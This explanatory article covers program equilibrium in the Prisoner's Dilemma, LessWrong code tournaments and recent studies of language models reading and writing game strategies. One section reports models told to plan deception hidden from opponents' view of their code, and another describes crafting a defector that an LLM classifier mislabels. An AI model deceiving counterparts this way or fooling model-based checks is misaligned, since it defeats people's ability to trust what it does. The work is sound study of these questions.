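For large k, PrudentBot(k) can prove that this program cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, because both facts follow from a simple text comparison. Both programs therefore cooperate, and switching to this program raises the player's payoff from 0 to 2. If the required proofs do fit, the two PrudentBots cooperate and earn 2 each. Neither player can then earn more by switching, because PrudentBot is unexploitable. The pair is therefore an equilibrium exactly when the copies cooperate, and nobody knows whether they do.

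For any fixed k, one could in principle determine whether the search fails by checking every text of at most k symbols, so undecidability is not the obstacle here. Two DupocBots cooperate when their searches succeed, so neither has to prove that a search fails.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculate how much the open cases matter in a game with eight admissible programs, among which players may choose at random. The outcomes of two pairings, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against a related testing program, depend on whether the required proofs fit. If they do not fit, the equilibria form three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. If they do fit, there are two more equilibria, in which mutual cooperation has probability 14/27 and 43/147. The fully cooperative group is the same in both cases, and in each of its equilibria both players submit DupocBot with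 probability at least 1/9.

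## Tournaments and language models that read code

The results described so far concern programs that do exactly what their authors intended. In 2013 and 2014, members of the online forum LessWrong held two tournaments for programs that people had written to a deadline. More recent experiments use language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, including computer code. A language model can write a player's program and try to predict what another player's program will do.

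### The 2013 tournament

The forum user AlexMennen ran the first tournament. Each entrant submitted one function written in Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the others.

A program that returned anything else, or nothing, got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. A player therefore couldn't score more points by failing to finish than by defecting, and couldn't gain points by making an opponent fail.

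AlexMennen's post *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* lists 21 entries. The top three programs all ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected 80% of the time, and the next two defected half the time.

The official scores came from a single run, so luck played a large part. Three entries always cooperated, and although they were behaviourally equivalent, they scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader later ran the whole tournament another 100 times:

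| Entrant | Official score | Average of 100 runs | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with CooperateBots; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| **selbram** | 34 | 36.15 | Simulated the opponent; defected in every official match |
| **Margaret Sy** | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random, 80% of the time |
| **BloodyShrimp** | 34 | 34.37 | Simulated the opponent; defected if the opponent's code changed size |
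| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | 36 | 32.48 | Defected at random, half the time |
| **rpglover64** | 38 | 32.03 | Defected at random, half the time |
| **Three CooperateBots** | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each | Always cooperated |

On average, two programs that responded to the opponent's code did better than the official winner.

### How the entrants used the code

Before the deadline, entrants discussed MimicBot, which works like the ε-grounded FairBot. Selbram expected many MimicBots and submitted one with an extra check, intended to make it defect against programs that did not really simulate their opponents. Few other entrants submitted MimicBots, and selbram's program defected against everyone.

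Simulation works poorly against random programs because each run is a separate draw. A program that runs Margaret Sy's program once and copies the result cooperates 20% of the time, whatever her program then does in the match. In 16% of matches, it cooperates while hers defects. Random play still does badly against such a copier, earning 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.4 at the standard payoffs, while always cooperating earns 2. Random play did well in the tournament because many other entries were easy to exploit. One reader checked the programs that had cooperated with selbram's and found that all but two would always have cooperated with DefectBot.

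Quinn's program resembled Idler, the program that outlasts its opponent's step limit and then defects. An opponent that simulated it twice without setting its own time limit would exceed the ten-second limit and score 0. Quinn explained that such an opponent would probably have defected anyway, which would have given both players 1 point. The delay therefore lowered a rival's score without raising Quinn's. Lowering a rival's score is useful only in a contest where the highest total wins, so the tournament rewarded some behaviour that has no value in an ordinary program game.

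Some programs failed because of mistakes. A variant of PrudentBot by the entrant nshepperd crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's built-in command for running code. The program that finished last searched its opponent's text for words such as "quine", "eval" and "thread". It would have cooperated with DefectBot because DefectBot contains none of these words.

One entrant who submitted a CooperateBot had tried out many of the strategies suggested on the forum. CooperateBot ranked fairly well in these trials because many of the strategies tested whether an opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. The entrant also lacked the time to write anything more complex in Scheme.

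### Simulation as a built-in operation

The organiser of the second tournament, tetronian2, set out its rules in *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament*. Programs could use the tournament software to run their opponent from any history of moves they chose, but they could no longer read its code. Each match had 100 rounds, with five seconds per round. In each round, two cooperators scored 3 points each and two defectors scored 1 each. If only one program defected, it scored 5 and the cooperator scored 0.

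A reader objected that simulation reveals much less than source code and makes programs like CliqueBot impossible. Tetronian2 agreed but said the restriction was deliberate.

Under these rules, two programs can simulate each other without an endless regress if each simulation concerns a later round, because the match ends after round 100. Simulating later rounds also helps with a problem in games of known length. Tit-for-tat loses 297 to 302 against a program that plays tit-for-tat until the last round and then defects. The best reply to that program is to defect one round earlier, and repeating the argument leads to defection from the start.

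One entrant showed how simulation can stop this unravelling:

```
def Foresight(history, round):
    if anyone has defected in history:
        return D
    if round == 98:
        simulate the opponent in rounds 99 and 100,
            assuming that both players cooperate until then
        if it defects in either, or runs out of time:
            return D
    return C
```

An opponent that always cooperates earns 300 points against Foresight. One that first defects in round 98 or earlier gains 2 points in that round but loses at least 2 in each of the two or more rounds that remain. If a deterministic opponent would first defect in round 99 or 100, Foresight detects this in round 98 and defects from then on, so the opponent earns at most 3 points in the last three rounds instead of 9. If the simulations are accurate, two copies of Foresight cooperate throughout and are in equilibrium.

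Eleven programs entered, and the organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times. Each time, all the programs played one another, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one program remained or the survivors tied. DefectBot always dropped out in the first stage. CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot shared first place. Both ran simulations to find out whether an opponent would punish defection, and cooperated if it would. In 963 of the tournaments they tied with a third program that worked similarly.

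Simulation only partly explains the better results. SimHatingTitForTat, which ran no simulations, had the second-highest average score in the first stage. Unlike the 2013 programs, it could respond to what its opponent had already done.

Time limits also caused trouble because the function that stopped slow simulations behaved unpredictably when one timed simulation ran inside another. Before the deadline, an entrant tested TrollBot, which simulated its opponent for at most ten milliseconds and then played the opposite move, or cooperated if time ran out. By another entrant's calculation, TrollBot and one of the sample programs should both have run out of time and cooperated, but TrollBot won 500 to 0.

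### Predicting a program's behaviour from its text

The 2013 entrants had to write their own code for analysing opponents, but a language model can read a program without it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used a test called SPARC to measure how well language models do this. The test uses 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library. The strategies average 76 lines of code, and 85 of them make random choices.

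The model reads a strategy's code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all of the first ten rounds against CooperateBot. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the strategies to get the correct answers. They repeated the test after removing the comments and replacing the names of the strategies, and again after replacing all names, including those of variables and functions, with meaningless strings.

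| Model | Original code | Strategy names and comments removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Qwen 2.5 Coder, reasoning step by step** | 83.0% | 80.1% | 75.9% |
| **Qwen 2.5 Coder, answering at once** | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

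CliqueBot fails to recognise a copy of itself if a single variable has been renamed. The better models in the table scored only a few percentage points lower when every name was changed. All the models did worse on strategies that make random choices.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The strategies and articles about them may also have been in the models' training data, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge. Replacing names makes a strategy harder for a model to recognise but doesn't change the structure of the code.

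Every question in SPARC is decidable, because running the strategy for ten rounds gives the answer. SPARC does not test whether a model can recognise equivalent programs. Against a cooperator, the right answer is the same for tit-for-tat and CooperateBot, since both cooperate for all ten rounds, but the two behave differently against DefectBot. SPARC also leaves out the circular case in which an opponent's action depends on what it predicts about the program reading it.

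### A classifier that makes mistakes

A player could submit a version of CautiousBot, here called ModelBot, that replaces the verifier with a language model's prediction of what the opponent will do. If the model always answers within some time limit, ModelBot always halts, so it must treat some equivalent opponents differently unless it takes the same action against everyone. In the SPARC scores, for example, o4-mini got about nine fewer strategies right when all the names were meaningless than when only the strategy names were missing, even though replacing names does not change what a strategy does. Some of that difference may be chance.

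Such a classifier can still be highly accurate. Rice's theorem implies that any such classifier is wrong about some programs, but those programs may be rare among the ones people write. Unlike CautiousBot's verifier, a language model can give a definite answer that is wrong, so ModelBot can cooperate with a defector.

How much the mistakes matter depends on how often they occur. Suppose the model mistakes a defector for a cooperator with probability a, and a cooperator for a defector with probability b. At the standard payoffs, ModelBot's opponent expects

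- 3(1 − b) − 1 = 2 − 3b from cooperating, and
- 3a from defecting.

Cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting whenever the error rates a and b add up to less than 2/3, so even a mediocre classifier can give opponents a good reason to cooperate. If both error rates are 12%, the expected payoff is 1.64 for a cooperator and 0.36 for a defector.

This calculation assumes that opponents cannot influence the error rates. A player who can query the same model could write many defectors and submit one that the model classifies as a cooperator. For that program, a is close to 1, so its player earns about 3 and ModelBot's player about −1. An average over library strategies does not measure how hard such a program is to find, because nobody wrote those strategies to fool a language model.

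If programs can call the model themselves, another version of Contrarian can query the model about its own program text and do the opposite of the model's answer. In the program games that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran, submitted programs could not call a language model.

### Programs written by language models

In these games, two copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a series of ten matches. Before each match, each copy received its opponent's program from the previous match and the results so far. It then described a strategy in words and turned it into Python. Each program could read the other's current code during the match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran ten such series for each pairing.

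One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the 2014 tournament. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The instructions gave each copy one of three objectives, all of which included maximising its score. The cooperative version added that it should not deceive or harm its opponent, the deceptive version added that it could mislead its opponent where this helped, and the third version added neither.

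All three types earned the most against the cooperative type. The other two exploited the cooperative programs only moderately. In the Coin Game the copies without special instructions did best, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the ranking varied with the pairing.

After the first match, the programs relied much less on their opponent's code and responded to past moves instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. The models still read their opponent's code between matches and reacted to it. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies and judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program. Most of the code reading therefore happened before a match, when the model could still rewrite its program.

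The deceptive instructions come closest to testing whether code can mislead a reader. They said that the opponent would see the code, and told the model to plan any deception in the description of its strategy without revealing it in the program. GPT-4o read these descriptions, which the opponent could not see, and looked for programs that seemed mainly designed to mislead. The model wrote such programs with any frequency only under the deceptive instructions.

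Even so, the deceptive type did not score much higher than its opponents. This model therefore gained little from trying to deceive a copy of itself. Its opponents may not have seen through the attempts, since tit-for-tat limits an exploiter's gains without any understanding of the exploiter's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured payoffs, but not whether a particular program caused the opposing model to make a false prediction.

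Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Coin Game, the copies without special instructions took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative copies and a population of deceptive copies were both stable. The paper calls these outcomes approximate program equilibria. However, the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, while a program equilibrium requires that no player could earn more by switching to any other program.

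### Strategies written in prose

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaces programs with strategies written as short documents in ordinary English. In each round, one player is the dictator and can either share 60 units equally or take them all. A language model reads the dictator's and the recipient's documents and returns the decision that follows from the dictator's.

Part of the motivation comes from the 2013 tournament, in which random play succeeded. Glass takes this as a sign that code analysis had failed, but the random programs did not finish first on average in the 100 further runs, which support a weaker conclusion.

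A player who receives v units gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so each further unit is worth less than the one before. Sharing gives both players 3.43, and taking gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient nothing. Every pair plays twice, once in each role, and the combined payoffs have the same ranking as in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Other player shares | Other player takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 6.87 | 3.43 |
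| **Take** | 7.55 | 4.11 |

The main tournament had nine strategies, and each also played a copy of itself:

| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Anyone who would share with Mirror | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Cooperators, except those that are too generous to others | 59.01 |
| **Chivalry** | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Strategies that reciprocate cooperation | 56.30 |
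| **Anti-exploiter** | Strategies that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| **Universalizability** | Strategies whose copies would cooperate with each other | 55.62 |
| **Intelligence** | Strategies whose decisions depend on the recipient | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | Everyone | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | Nobody | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Mirror beat the coalition by 0.05. The coalition took from five strategies that Mirror shared with, and gained 0.68 each time. But Chivalry refused to share with the coalition in return, so the coalition lost 3.43.

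A player in this game should write its strategy clearly, because a strategy loses 3.43 if a dictator wrongly concludes that it is uncooperative, but only 0.68 if it wrongly shares with someone.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions in the main tournament. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements all involved borderline judgements, such as whether a strategy counts as too generous. Eight of the answers counted as Fable 5's came from an older model, because a safety filter had wrongly flagged the text of Chivalry as a cybersecurity risk.

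The decisions also allow a check that Glass does not describe. Mirror should share with exactly those who share with Mirror, and Chivalry with exactly those who share with Generous. The model made each decision separately, and both rules hold in all nine cases, so it correctly predicted how it would interpret the other documents. That is easier than predicting a program, whose behaviour does not depend on the reader's interpretation.

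When Mirror meets its own copy, the documents do not determine the outcome, because sharing and taking are both consistent with the rule. The same is true of the matching strategies of van der Hoek and colleagues. The model selected sharing, which Glass attributes to the model rather than to the strategy, so two Mirrors cooperate only if the interpreter selects sharing.

Everyone submitting Selfish is still a Nash equilibrium, because no strategy earns more than 4.11 against it. Glass also simulated populations in which successful strategies become more common, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. With strong selection, about 80% of the populations ended with equal shares of Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator. The rest ended with a mixture in which Chivalry protects Generous from exploitation. Selfish nearly disappeared in both outcomes.
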